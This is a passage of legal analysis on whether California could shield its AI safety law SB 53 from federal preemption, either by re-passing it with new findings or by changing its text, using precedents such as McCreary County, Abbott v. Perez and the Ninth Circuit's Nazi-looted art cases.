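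California could try to improve its position by passing the law again with new findings. Supreme Court cases about other constitutional questions are mixed on whether this would help. In *McCreary County v. ACLU* (2005), two Kentucky counties displayed the Ten Commandments in their courthouses, then changed the displays and their stated reasons after being sued. The Court considered the whole history and did not believe the new explanation. In *Abbott v. Perez* (2018), however, it refused to presume that a later Texas legislature had the same discriminatory intent as an earlier one.

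The Ninth Circuit's art cases suggest that California would do better to change the law itself. After losing *Von Saher*, the state gave people more time to recover stolen art from museums and dealers, whether or not the Nazis had taken it. The Ninth Circuit held in *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation* (2013) that this broader law was not preempted on its face, even though the loss in *Von Saher* had prompted it.

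New findings alone would do little to protect SB 53 while its text still required companies to manage catastrophic risk, and they might even weaken its defense. Legislators would now know what federal law prohibited, and a committee that replaced "safety" with "consumer information" would give a challenger the kind of record that California has so far avoided making. A general law requiring AI companies to publish accurate information about their products would be easier to defend, but it would abandon much of SB 53's purpose.

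This problem may arise in practice with California's next AI bill. If the legislature takes up the governor's November 2026 recommendations for minimum safety standards and emergency shutdowns, members may be debating them while Congress considers the FRONTIER Act or a successor. Unlike SB 53's supporters, they would then have a particular federal clause in mind when they explained their votes.
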